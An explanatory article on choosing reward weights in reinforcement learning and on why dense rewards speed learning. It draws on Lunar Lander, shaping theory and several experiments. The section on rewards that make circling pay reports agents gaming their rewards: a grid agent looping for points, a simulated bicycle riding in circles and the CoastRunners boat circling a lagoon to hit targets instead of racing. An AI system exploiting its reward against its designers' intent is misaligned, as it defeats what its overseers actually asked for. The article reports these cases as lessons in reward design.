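# How people choose reward weights in reinforcement learning, and why they prefer dense rewards to sparse ones

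## Reward functions as weighted sums, and what dense and sparse mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a number called reward. Engineers use it to train game players, robot arms, driving software and language models. In many of these uses, a person writes the rule that produces the reward, usually by multiplying each of several measurements by a chosen number and adding the results. Those numbers affect what the program learns to do, as does whether the reward gives useful feedback at most steps or only when the program succeeds or fails.

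Researchers call the learning program the agent. At each step, the agent observes its situation (the state), takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Formally, a policy gives each state a probability distribution over actions, so the agent's choices may be random. A trajectory, or episode, is one complete run from start to end.

The agent's aim concerns the whole run, so the rewards have to add up to something. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, write the return of a trajectory as

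G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A discount factor of 1 means that late rewards count as much as early ones. At 0.99, a reward of 100 that arrives 300 steps from now counts for only about 5. The best policy (the literature says "optimal") is the one with the highest return on average.

### Eight weights for landing a spacecraft

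Most tasks involve several things that a designer cares about at once. For driving, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and the passengers' experience, among others. Someone has to measure each of these and then combine the measurements into a single number. The usual way is a weighted sum:

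r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a reward component, meaning one measurement, and each w is its weight. The whole rule is the reward function.

Lunar Lander, a small simulation that researchers often use for teaching and testing, is a good example. The agent flies a two-dimensional craft that starts at the top of the screen with a random push, and its goal is to land on a pad between two flags. Fifty times a second, it can fire the main engine, fire a side engine or do nothing. The run ends when the craft crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest, or after 1,000 steps. Muslimani and colleagues chose Lunar Lander for a study in which practitioners set the weights by hand, partly because its reward has eight components, while other standard test tasks have two to four.

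The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page, the simulation's official documentation, gives the default weights for leg contact, the engines and how the episode ends, but describes distance, speed and tilt only in words. The weights for those three are in the source code, *lunar_lander.py*.

| Component | Default weight |
|---|---|
| Change in distance to the pad | −100 |
| Change in speed | −100 |
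| Change in tilt | −100 |
| Change in number of legs touching the ground | +10 |
| Side engine firing | −0.03 |
| Main engine firing | −0.3 |
| Crash, or leaving the screen | −100 |
| Safe landing (coming to rest) | +100 |

The first four components are changes from one step to the next. A negative weight on the change in distance therefore rewards getting closer, and the agent gains 10 points when a leg touches down but loses them if the leg lifts off again. (Potential-based shaping also rewards changes in a score, and under certain conditions it guides the agent without changing which policy is best.) On the last step of a landing or a crash, the +100 or −100 replaces the reward from the other components.

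In one mid-flight step, for example, the lander might get 0.01 units closer and speed up by 0.005 with its main engine on. The reward would be 100 × 0.01 − 100 × 0.005 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the agent would receive only that total.

The small amounts add up over a whole run. The lander starts about 1.4 units from the pad, so it earns about 140 points on the descent for distance alone. This matches Gym's older documentation, *Lunar Lander*, which gives about 100 to 140 points for moving from the top of the screen to the pad and coming to rest. A run counts as a solution if it scores at least 200 points.

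### Weights as exchange rates

Because every component is measured in points, a gain in any one can offset a loss in another. If the main engine has a weight of −0.3 per frame and the side engine −0.03, firing the main engine for one frame reduces the reward as much as firing the side engine for ten. An agent that maximises this reward will trade one off against the other at that rate, whether or not anyone intended it.

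The weights also determine how much fuel a safe landing is worth. A safe landing scores 200 points more than a crash, and firing the main engine for 667 frames, a little over thirteen seconds, loses the same amount. If late rewards count in full and all else is equal, the best policy will burn up to thirteen extra seconds of fuel to turn a crash into a landing. According to a comment in the source code, a competent landing uses about 30 points of fuel, so fuel matters at the default weights, but much less than avoiding a crash.

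A weight can only be interpreted together with the unit of its component. Lunar Lander gives horizontal distance and tilt the same weight, −100, but it measures distance in half-screens and tilt in radians, so the equal weights don't show that the designer cared equally about distance and tilt. Half the screen is 300 pixels wide, so a weight of −⅓ on horizontal distance in pixels would give the same reward.

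The discount factor also changes the rates at which outcomes trade off when they occur at different times, so the same weights can favour different behaviour under different discount factors. With γ at 0.99, the 200-point difference between crashing and landing is worth only about 10 points to an agent 300 steps from the ground. That equals the penalty for about 33 frames of main engine use now, compared with 667 frames without discounting.

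The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander-Continuous* is a version of the simulation that keeps the reward as four separate numbers instead of a weighted sum: the crash or landing, the guidance on the way down, main-engine fuel and side-engine fuel. If one landing uses less fuel and another has a smoother descent, someone has to decide how much weight to give each number before either landing can be called better.

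### Sparse and dense

A sparse reward is the same at nearly every step and changes only rarely, typically on success or failure. A dense reward gives informative feedback at most steps. Lunar Lander's default reward is dense, since almost every movement changes the distance, the speed or the tilt. If a designer set the first six weights to zero and kept the last two, the reward would be sparse. The agent would receive nothing for hundreds of steps, then +100 or −100.

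People use both words loosely. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, offer a formal version. They treat a task as a network in which each state is a point and each possible move is an arrow from one point to another. Most arrows carry the same base reward, usually zero. The reward density is the share of arrows that carry more than the base:

D = |E⁺| / |E|

Here E is the set of all arrows and E⁺ is the set of arrows with a reward above the base. In the paper's example, a small grid with one exit, three of the 101 arrows lead to the exit, so D is 3/101, or about 0.03. A reward is sparse if D is above zero but much smaller than 1. The definition sets no threshold, so D is better for ranking tasks than for classifying them as sparse or dense.

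Density is also a poor measure of how hard a task is. Using the same grid, Molinghen and Lenaerts disabled up to four of the unrewarded moves, one after another. This raised the density slightly, because the three rewarded moves became a larger share of the total, but an agent moving at random reached the exit less often.

A reward can be non-zero at every step and still count as sparse. Suppose the agent gets −1 at every step until it succeeds. This reward is sparse because a step toward the goal and a step away from it both get −1, so the agent can't tell from the reward which was which.

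The Farama Foundation's *Reach* page, which documents a simulated robot arm, uses the labels this way. The arm has to move its gripper to a target. In the "sparse" version, the reward is −1 while the gripper is more than five centimetres from the target and 0 otherwise. In the "dense" version, the reward is the negative of the distance to the target, so it rises as the gripper gets closer.

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, give their agent −1 at every step, including the last, and end the episode when it reaches the goal. The reward never varies, so all the information is in the length of the run. A run of 40 steps has a return of −40, and a run of 90 steps has a return of −90. They call this an extreme form of sparse reward, which seems right, although its density is exactly zero and so falls just outside the formal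 definition. For this sort of reward, the informal test of whether the reward distinguishes one step from another works better than the formula.

### Two things that can happen when the numbers change

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. If a landing has a return of 240 and a crash has a return of −60, multiplying all the weights by ten changes the returns to 2,400 and −600. The landing still has the higher return, and the order of any other pair of trajectories, or of averages over many trajectories, also stays the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this positive linear scaling, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes it among the changes to a reward that preserve the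 set of optimal policies. The number must be positive because multiplying by −1 would reverse the order and give the crash the higher return.

So eight weights contain only seven numbers' worth of information about which policy is best. Dividing Lunar Lander's default weights by 100 gives −1 for distance, speed, tilt and crashing, +1 for landing, +0.1 for a leg, −0.003 for the main engine and −0.0003 for the side engine, and the best policy stays the same. Two designers whose weights look very different may agree completely, so anyone comparing their weights has to compare the ratios.

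This is true of the best policy, but training can still go differently. Some common algorithms, including the one that both Muslimani and colleagues and Vasan and colleagues used, add a bonus for keeping the agent's actions somewhat random. In Skalse and colleagues' formula for such methods, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its expected return times a fixed constant. Scaling up the rewards has the same effect as raising that constant, so the agent ends up acting less randomly unless someone adjusts the bonus to match.

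Adding a number to the reward at every step looks just as harmless. It isn't, when runs can differ in length. Take the task with −1 per step and compare two routes to the goal:

| Reward at each step | 5-step route | 20-step route | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5 | −20 | Reach the goal as fast as possible |
| 0 (after adding 1) | 0 | 0 | Any policy at all |
| +1 (after adding 2) | +5 | +20 | Never reach the goal |

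*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point by shifting the reward for each step from −1 to +1. Reaching the goal then ends the episode and stops any further reward, so the best policy avoids the goal.

Lunar Lander can have the same problem. Suppose a designer adds a small bonus of 1 point per step for staying in the air. A good landing that takes 300 steps and used to earn 200 points now earns 500. A lander that hovers with its main engine on until the 1,000-step cut-off loses 300 points to fuel but collects 1,000 from the bonus, for a total of 700 before any points for getting near the pad. Hovering now earns more than landing, even though the original weights haven't changed.

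Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the best policy if all runs are the same length, because every return rises by the same amount. In *Reach*, each run lasts 50 steps by default, even if the robot arm finds the target sooner. Adding 1 to each step's reward therefore changes the rewards from −1 and 0 to 0 and 1 without changing the best policy.

### The reward and the task metric

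The return is therefore a bad measure of whether training went well. A designer can make it ten times larger by multiplying all the weights by ten, with no change in how the lander flies, so returns under different reward functions can't be compared directly.

So researchers need a task metric, a measure of success that stays fixed while the reward changes. Muslimani and colleagues use the share of runs in which the lander touches down with at least one leg on the pad. To score a reward function, they train an agent with it from five random starting points, take five late versions of the policy from each training run, and fly each version five times, for a total of 125 landing attempts.

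That metric and the default reward measure different things. The reward gives +100 for coming to rest on or off the pad. A lander that settles on level ground 0.4 half-screens to one side of the pad's centre loses about 40 points for distance and collects the rest, but it counts as a failure under the metric. The metric also ignores fuel, which the reward counts at every step. Even so, agents trained on the default reward landed on the pad in all of Muslimani and colleagues' test runs. A reward can differ from the metric and still produce behaviour that scores well on it, but a designer has to measure both to find out.

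## Why dense rewards speed up learning

Designers usually reward an agent for more than how a run ends. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) observe in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that practitioners often put hints about how to do a task into its reward, although in principle the reward only has to specify what the task is. Designers add these hints for three reasons. An untrained agent rarely reaches a distant goal by chance. If it does reach the goal, it can't tell from one late reward which of its earlier actions mattered. Designers also want to know early on whether training is working.

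### Twenty choices in a row

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between left and right, and only one sequence succeeds. An agent that guesses at random has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of getting all 20 right, so it needs 1,048,576 episodes on average to earn its first reward. Until then, every episode returns zero, which rules out only one sequence. An agent that never repeated a failed sequence would still need about half a million episodes on average.

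If the agent instead gets a point for each right choice as soon as it makes it, it knows all 20 right answers after one episode, and the second episode can be perfect. Even if a wrong choice ended the episode immediately, the agent would need at most 21 episodes, because each failure reveals one right answer and there are only 20 to find.

No learning algorithm can avoid a long search on every task. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) considers tasks with T steps, A possible actions at each step and no randomness in what the actions do. It proves that, for any learning algorithm, there is a task of this kind on which the algorithm needs about Aᵀ/2 episodes to have an even chance of finding the best policy. With two actions and 20 steps, that is about 524,000 episodes.

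Dense rewards help with credit assignment as well as exploration, so they are useful even after the agent has succeeded. Suppose a lander fires its engines more or less at random for 300 steps, happens to land and receives +100. Some of the 300 actions helped, some did harm and many made no difference, but the agent can only tell which were which by comparing many runs. Laud and DeJong (2003) explain in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* that the later a reward arrives after an action, the more other actions lie in between, and the weaker the reward is as evidence about that action. This problem is extreme for language models. Zhang (2025) points out in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* that the usual training method scores a response only once it is complete, so a single number is the only feedback on every word choice in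 it.

Early signs of progress can save designers time. Under a sparse reward, the return stays at its minimum until the agent first succeeds, so a designer can't tell from a flat curve whether the agent needs another day of training or the code has a bug. A dense return usually starts changing much sooner, but a rise indicates progress on the task only if the task metric rises too.

### The reward horizon

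Laud and DeJong turned the credit-assignment argument into a theory. A task has a reward horizon of H if, at any point along the best policy's path, an agent can find the best next action by looking only H steps ahead. They also require that returns not vary so much that the best option is hard to tell from the second best. In the 20-choice task, the reward horizon is 20 with a single final reward and 1 with a point for each choice. On this account, shaping speeds up learning by shortening the reward horizon.

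They then built an algorithm that exploits a short horizon. In each state it tries every plan of length H often enough to compare them, fixes the first action of the best plan and moves on. The number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with H, but depends only on the states that the best policy is likely to visit, not on all the states in the task. With four actions and no randomness, there are 4 plans of length one, 1,024 of length five and over a billion of length fifteen.

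To test whether an ordinary learning algorithm also benefits from frequent rewards, the researchers trained a simulated two-legged walker to travel as far as it could in about 30 actions. They used the best shaping reward from their earlier work and changed only how often the walker received it.

| Shaping reward | Episodes until the walker averaged 11 metres |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
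| Averaged and paid every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| Averaged and paid every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

Each figure comes from the average of ten training runs. The figures fall in the order the theory predicts, and *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) reports that the prediction also held in a grid task with random moves. But giving the reward fifteen times less often only roughly tripled the training time, which is far from exponential growth. The exponential figure applies to an algorithm that tries every plan, which the walker's algorithm did not do.

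Littman and his co-authors (2022) use similar ideas to advise designers to choose rewards that leave a wide gap between the best action and the others, and that let the agent work with a short horizon.

### What an approximate guide saves

Laud and DeJong's theory explains why a short horizon helps, but it takes the shaping reward to be accurate. Gupta and colleagues asked how much a designer's rough knowledge is worth. In their set-up, the designer supplies a guide Ṽ(s), an estimate for each state s of the best return still available from there, V*(s). The guide may be wrong, but only up to some factor β:

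Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

If β is 1.5 and the guide gives a state 10 points, the true figure lies between 10 and 15.

Their algorithm starts from a standard method that gives the agent a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It scales this bonus by the guide, so that the agent explores unpromising states less, and caps the agent's estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s). Because of the cap, the agent can drop an action after a limited number of tries if it looks worse than the best alternative even at the highest value the guide allows. The agent then also stops visiting states it could reach only through that action.

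The result is an upper bound on regret, the total return that the agent loses during training by not yet following the best policy. For the standard method, the main term of this bound grows with the square root of the number of states. For the guided method, only the states that the guide couldn't rule out count. Considering only the main term, halving the number of these states halves the number of episodes needed to bring the average loss per episode down to a given level. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the exit is on the left, a good guide rules out the right half.

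Simulations on small mazes supported this. The guide greatly reduced training in a double corridor, where half the states led nowhere useful, but helped much less in a single corridor, where all exploration led the same way. Guides with a β of 1.2 and 1.5 worked about equally well, but a very loose guide slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal.

This is good evidence that approximate knowledge can reduce the experience an agent needs, but the method differs from what most designers do. The proof covers tasks with finitely many states and rewards between 0 and 1, and the algorithm uses the guide in the bonus and the cap. A designer who adds a distance term to the reward and runs a standard algorithm gets no such guarantee. The assumption is also demanding, because the guide has to be within some finite factor of the truth everywhere, including in states the designer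 never thought about. This is still required even though Gupta and colleagues show that the algorithm can choose β from a list during training.

### Late feedback and all-or-nothing feedback

A reward that arrives only at the end of an episode can be called "sparse" or "delayed". Such a reward can be easy or hopeless to learn from, depending on whether it is graded or all-or-nothing.

If the agent in the 20-choice example is given only its total score, after the last choice, the horizon is as long as it can be by Laud and DeJong's definition, but the task is still easy. The agent can make any 20 choices, then change one per episode and keep each change that raises the total. It needs at most 21 episodes, the same as when a wrong choice ended the run.

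Laidlaw and colleagues' later theory accounts for this. They analyse a simple procedure: try every sequence of the next k actions, finish the episode with random actions, repeat this m times for each sequence, and take the first action of the sequence with the best average return. The effective horizon is

H = k + log_A(m)

with k and m as small as the task allows, and the procedure needs about T²Aᴴ steps in total. When only one sequence earns a reward, H is about as large as T. When every right action earns a point, H barely grows with T, and it stays the same if all the points arrive at the end.

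The agent's random actions explain why it learns faster in the graded version. There, a right first choice raises the average total by one point. Random variation in the other 19 choices moves the total by about two points either way, but the agent can average that out over a few dozen runs. In the all-or-nothing version, a right first choice raises the chance of success only from zero to 1 in 524,288.

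To test the theory, Laidlaw and colleagues computed complete maps of 155 deterministic tasks from Atari games and other common benchmarks, then trained standard algorithms on them. In 104 of the tasks, the averages from random play were enough to identify the best action at every step. PPO, one of the most widely used algorithms, found the best policy in 80 of those 104 tasks but in only 15 of the other 51. The theory was worse at predicting the effect of shaping. Across 77 shaped versions of 33 grid tasks, the correlation between the predicted and measured change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for a second algorithm, DQN. Laidlaw and colleagues call these predictions accurate, which seems generous, although three of the five formulas they compared ignore the reward and so predict no effect.

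### Two comparisons from 2026

In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator to solve puzzles by producing a video of the solution. In Maze, it draws a path to the exit, and in FlowFree, it joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill a grid without crossing. They trained the model on solution videos, then used reinforcement learning with either a sparse reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, or a dense reward that gave partial credit. FlowFree's dense reward was a weighted sum: 0.35 for keeping the given dots in place, 0.30 for connecting the colours, 0.20 for filling the grid and 0.15 for drawing valid paths between dots.

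| Puzzles solved (%) | Before reinforcement learning | Success-only reward, 1,000 steps | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| FlowFree | 2.4 | 2.5 | 7.9 |

On Maze, the dense reward brought no gain over the success-only reward, since a gap of 0.7 points on 1,000 test puzzles could easily be chance. On FlowFree, training with the success-only reward did not improve the success rate, which stayed between 2.3% and 2.6% at every measurement during the run. The dense reward roughly tripled the success rate but still left more than nine in ten puzzles unsolved.

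For each puzzle, the model produces 16 videos, and the algorithm compares their rewards. If all 16 fail, they all get zero, and the algorithm has no differences to learn from. If all puzzles were equally hard, a success rate of 2.4% would leave about two thirds of the groups of 16 without a success. At 66.1%, that would almost never happen.

In the other comparison, the sparse reward caught up. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to turn a crystal until it lines up with an X-ray beam, a job that laboratories usually do by hand. The agent sees only the pattern of spots that the X-rays make. Its dense reward at step t is

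R = 100(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) / (d₀√t)

where d is the angle to the nearest target direction and d₀ is the angle at the start. A crystal that starts 40 degrees off and gets 10 degrees closer on the first step earns 25 points. The same progress on the fourth step earns 12.5, so the agent has a reason to hurry. Reaching the target adds 100.

The sparse version kept the final reward of 100 and replaced everything else with −1 per step. Over five training runs with simulated cubic crystals, agents learned more slowly from the sparse reward but performed just as well by the end. Early success was probably not very rare, because a cubic crystal has several equivalent target directions and the agent had 50 turns of up to ten degrees to get within five degrees of one of them.

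So the dense reward saved training time on this task and made no difference to the final result. (In Vasan and colleagues' robot experiments, the sparse reward even led to better final policies.)

### Which sparse tasks are hard

Zhu and colleagues' success-only reward was equally sparse on both puzzles, but before reinforcement learning began, the model succeeded more often on one than the other. Vasan and colleagues likewise found in robots that how often the untrained policy reaches the goal is a good early indicator of whether an agent will learn from a sparse reward. A designer can measure this rate in advance by running the starting policy a few hundred times, and it is a much better guide than the number of steps or the share of them that earn a reward. For the first 50 moves of the Atari game Freeway, Laidlaw and colleagues' worst-case formula gives more than 10²⁵ steps of training,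 but standard algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million.

When the starting success rate is low, it is often because the agent must do something that earns no reward in order to succeed. Molinghen and Lenaerts call this zero-incentive dynamics. They look for a bottleneck, which is a smallest set of moves such that every route from start to goal uses at least one of them. The bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of those moves earns more than the base reward.

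One test case is a grid world where several agents must get past laser beams to reach the exits. An agent can block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass, but it dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. Collecting a gem or reaching an exit earns a point, and getting past a beam earns nothing. Two algorithms designed to find their own subgoals did no better than a simpler method that had failed there in earlier work. Once crossing the beams earned a reward, both algorithms completed the task.

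On a smaller map, Molinghen and Lenaerts rewarded each agent's first crossing of each beam, but delayed the reward by zero to four steps. Agents did better with shorter delays, even though the reward density was the same. This fits the walker experiment and limits what one can conclude from the effective horizon. Late graded feedback is far better than none, but common algorithms still learn more slowly when it is delayed by a few steps.

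### Learning from a sparse reward

Designers can raise the success rate without putting hints in the reward, but none of the ways to do this works for every problem. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still lists sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning.

Demonstrations are the most direct method, and they can make a sparse reward workable if imitation alone gets the agent to succeed reasonably often. Zhu and colleagues' video model solved no mazes before it was shown any solutions. After five passes through 10,000 maze solutions, it solved 66.1%, and from there the success-only reward was enough. With the same number of FlowFree solutions, the model solved only 2.4% of those puzzles, and five more passes raised that to just 2.5%.

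Recordings without rewards can also help. In *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models*, Zheng, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a model on such recordings to predict which situations an agent will reach later, then adapted it to particular tasks. On 40 benchmark tasks, it raised success rates by 36% compared with other ways of using recordings. That comparison doesn't show how much this training helps an agent that would otherwise learn from scratch with a sparse reward.

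Hindsight experience replay lets an agent learn from failed runs by relabelling their goals. Suppose the robot arm in *Reach* aims for one point and stops 20 centimetres away. The training program stores the run a second time, with the place where the arm stopped as the target. The arm succeeded in that copy, so the agent learns something about reaching that place and, after many such copies, about reaching places in general. The method suits tasks whose goals are similar to one another. It does little for Lunar Lander, because a crash isn't a safe landing at some other spot. It also can't directly teach an agent to get past a barrier it has never crossed, because the substitute goals are all places the agent has already been.

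Graded tasks start easy and get harder. In one version, which *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes as a reverse curriculum, the agent starts close to the goal, and its starting point moves further away as it improves. For the 20 choices, the designer would begin with the first 19 already made correctly, so the agent finds the last one in at most two tries. The designer would then leave the agent the last two choices, then the last three, and so on. Forty episodes are enough, with no reward except the final one. But the designer has to be able to put the agent in the right starting positions, which here requires knowing most of the answer.

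Oppliger and colleagues did something similar with crystals. They started training within 15 degrees of the target and widened the range by 15 degrees each time the agent's success rate passed 90%, up to 90 degrees. For the two less symmetrical crystal types, agents trained this way needed fewer turns to align a crystal than agents trained on the full range from the start. Both groups also received the dense reward, so we can't tell from this experiment whether graded tasks could have replaced it.

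## How dense rewards change the task, and when they do not

Rewards for signs of progress count towards the return just as rewards for success do, so a dense reward can speed up learning but also change which policy is best.

### Rewards that make circling pay

Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of an agent that must cross a grid to a goal in as few steps as possible. To help, a designer might give it 1 point for each step towards the goal and nothing for any other step. The return is then the number of steps towards the goal, which the agent can increase indefinitely by repeatedly stepping away and back again.

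Suppose the agent starts five steps away. The direct route earns 5 points and ends the run. Repeatedly stepping forward and back earns 1 point every two steps, so it overtakes the direct route at the eleventh step and reaches 500 points after 1,000 steps. Discounting shrinks the loop's return but doesn't solve the problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless loop is worth about 50 points and the direct route about 4.9. To make finishing the better choice, the designer would have to add a bonus of about 49 points for reaching the goal, or about 499 with a discount factor of 0.999.

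In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Bahrpeyma recounts that a shaping reward for progress led the agent to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly instead of going to the goal. Part of every circle leads towards the goal, so the agent gains reward overall by circling if it loses less on the rest of the circle than it gains on that part. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually solved the task.

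OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect good racing and trained an agent on it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

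*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. This is a reasonable description, but the researchers who trained the agent used the game's score as the reward, rather than adding the targets as hints to a reward for winning the race. The targets therefore distorted a task that the researchers intended but had never written as a reward.

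Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a better learning algorithm can make such a mistake worse. A weak algorithm might never find the lagoon, and so might end up closer to what the designer wanted. Good behaviour in one training run is therefore limited evidence that a reward is sound.

A reward can make the right policy optimal for now and still be fragile. Knox considers a version that gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. The agent no longer gains by circling, but the reward depends on the designer's beliefs about which steps lead to the goal. If the designer is wrong about the route, or someone moves the goal, the agent will learn the wrong route. A reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't specify a route.

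### Potential-based shaping

The loop in the grid stops paying if a step away from the goal costs as much as a step towards it earns. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into a theorem. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. For a step from s to s', the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

and the agent receives it on top of the task reward. To see what this adds over a run, take three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and discount each reward as the return does:

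| Step | Shaping reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| 2 | γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| 3 | γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂) | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |

In the right-hand column, γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). They cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps, the same cancellation leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

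The term for the last state must also vanish. If a run never ends, the term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If a run can end, the usual solution is to set the potential of every end state to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run started. From a given start, shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it can't change which policy is best.

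In the grid, with minus the distance as the potential and γ at 0.99, the shaping terms give these totals from five steps away:

| Behaviour | 1 point per step towards the goal | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 4.9 | 5 |
| Step forward and back for ever | 50.3 | 5 |
| Stand still for ever | 0 | 5 |

The three now differ only in the task reward they earn, such as points for reaching the goal. But individual steps still earn different amounts. The first step towards the goal earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and the step back earns −0.95, so the agent gets immediate feedback on each move.

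The requirement that the potential be zero at the end of a run is easy to miss. In a board game with 1 point for a win, 0 for a loss and no discounting, the potential could be the number of pieces the agent is ahead. If the final position keeps its potential, an agent that loses while five pieces ahead gets 5 points, and one that wins with level pieces gets 1. Setting the potential to zero once the game is over subtracts the 5 points on the last move. According to Bahrpeyma, Grześ showed in 2017 that breaking this condition changes what the agent learns. Programs that learn the potential during training have to enforce the condition explicitly.

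Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of shaping reward, apart from rescaling the reward, is guaranteed to preserve the best policy if the designer can assume nothing about how the environment responds to actions. Other kinds can still preserve it in particular environments.

Potential-based shaping adds the same total reward to every policy, but it can still help an agent learn because it has the same effect as changing the agent's initial value estimates. Eric Wiewiora (2003) proved this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent* by comparing two agents that each keep a table of estimates of how good each action is. One starts all its estimates at zero and receives shaping. The other receives no shaping but starts its estimates for each state at that state's potential. The two agents make the same updates throughout training. If they always take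 the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random one, they also behave identically.

Potential-based shaping thus gives the agent a first guess. If the agent stores its estimates in a table, shaping with a potential has exactly the same effect as changing the initial estimates. Knox notes that Sutton and Barto, who wrote the standard textbook, advise designers to put their knowledge about good behaviour into the initial policy or the initial estimates instead of the reward.

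How fast the agent learns depends a lot on how well the potential estimates the best return available from each state. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by that state's potential. If the potential equals the best return, the best action has a value of zero and all worse actions have negative values. The agent then has to look only one step ahead, which is the shortest reward horizon in Laud and DeJong's theory. A bad estimate doesn't change which policy is best, but the agent has to unlearn it.

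### How nearly Lunar Lander's shaping cancels

The first four components of Lunar Lander's default reward come close to potential-based shaping. After each step, *lunar_lander.py* computes the score

Φ = −100 × distance − 100 × speed − 100 × tilt + 10 × legs on the ground

and rewards the change since the previous step. The copy of the task in the software library plangym includes a comment that if the lander moves away from the pad, "it loses reward back". Flying back and forth therefore earns nothing overall, at least without discounting.

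Without discounting, the four components add up to the score just before the final step minus the score at the start. (On the final step, +100 or −100 replaces the change in score.) The lander starts with a score of about −140, before the random push, and has a score of about +20 when it is upright and still on the pad. So every good landing on the pad earns about 160 points from these components, whether the lander came straight down or wandered first. Doubling all four weights would raise this to about 320, but the ranking among these landings would still depend only on engine use.

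The cancellation is incomplete because the code never sets the final score to zero, so a lander that settles 0.4 half-screens from the pad's centre loses 40 points. If the code followed the theorem exactly, this loss would disappear. The +100 is the same everywhere, so the reward would then not favour the pad over any other place where the lander could settle.

Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander* labels these four components "shaping reward", but the distance weight is also part of the task because it sets how much fuel the agent should spend on reaching the pad. At the default weights, those 40 points offset the fuel penalty for firing the main engine for 133 frames. If the designer doubled the distance weight, the 40 points would become 80 and offset the penalty for 267 frames.

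Discounting leaves another remainder, because the code computes Φ(s') − Φ(s) with no γ. This can be split into two parts:

Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s')

The part in square brackets is potential-based. The other part is the new state's score multiplied by 1 − γ, or 1% of the score when γ is 0.99. At a score of −100, this is a penalty of 1 point per step, more than three times the penalty for running the main engine. The agent loses by waiting because discounting makes the points for the descent worth less the later they arrive. When γ is 0.999, the penalty falls to 0.1 points per step, a third of the engine penalty.

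These weights affect how fast the agent learns, where it comes to rest and how quickly it lands. They probably have much less effect on which good landing on the pad it chooses, especially when γ is close to 1. Two designers could choose distance weights of −50 and −200 and still agree on what a good landing looks like.

### The theorem and neural networks

The theorem concerns which policy is best, but training may never find that policy. When an agent uses a neural network instead of a table, details that cancel out in theory can affect the result. Bahrpeyma describes experiments from 2025 in which Müller and Kudenko added the same constant to every potential. This shouldn't matter in theory, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount, but it made shaping measurably more effective for neural-network agents. They also found problems with continuous potentials that don't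 arise in the theory for tables.

Wiewiora's result suggests why adding a constant to the potential can affect learning. Adding 10 to every potential is like adding 10 to every starting value estimate, and an agent whose starting estimates are too high explores differently from one whose estimates are too low. An untrained network's estimates are usually near zero, so a designer may have to choose the potential's overall level as well as its shape.

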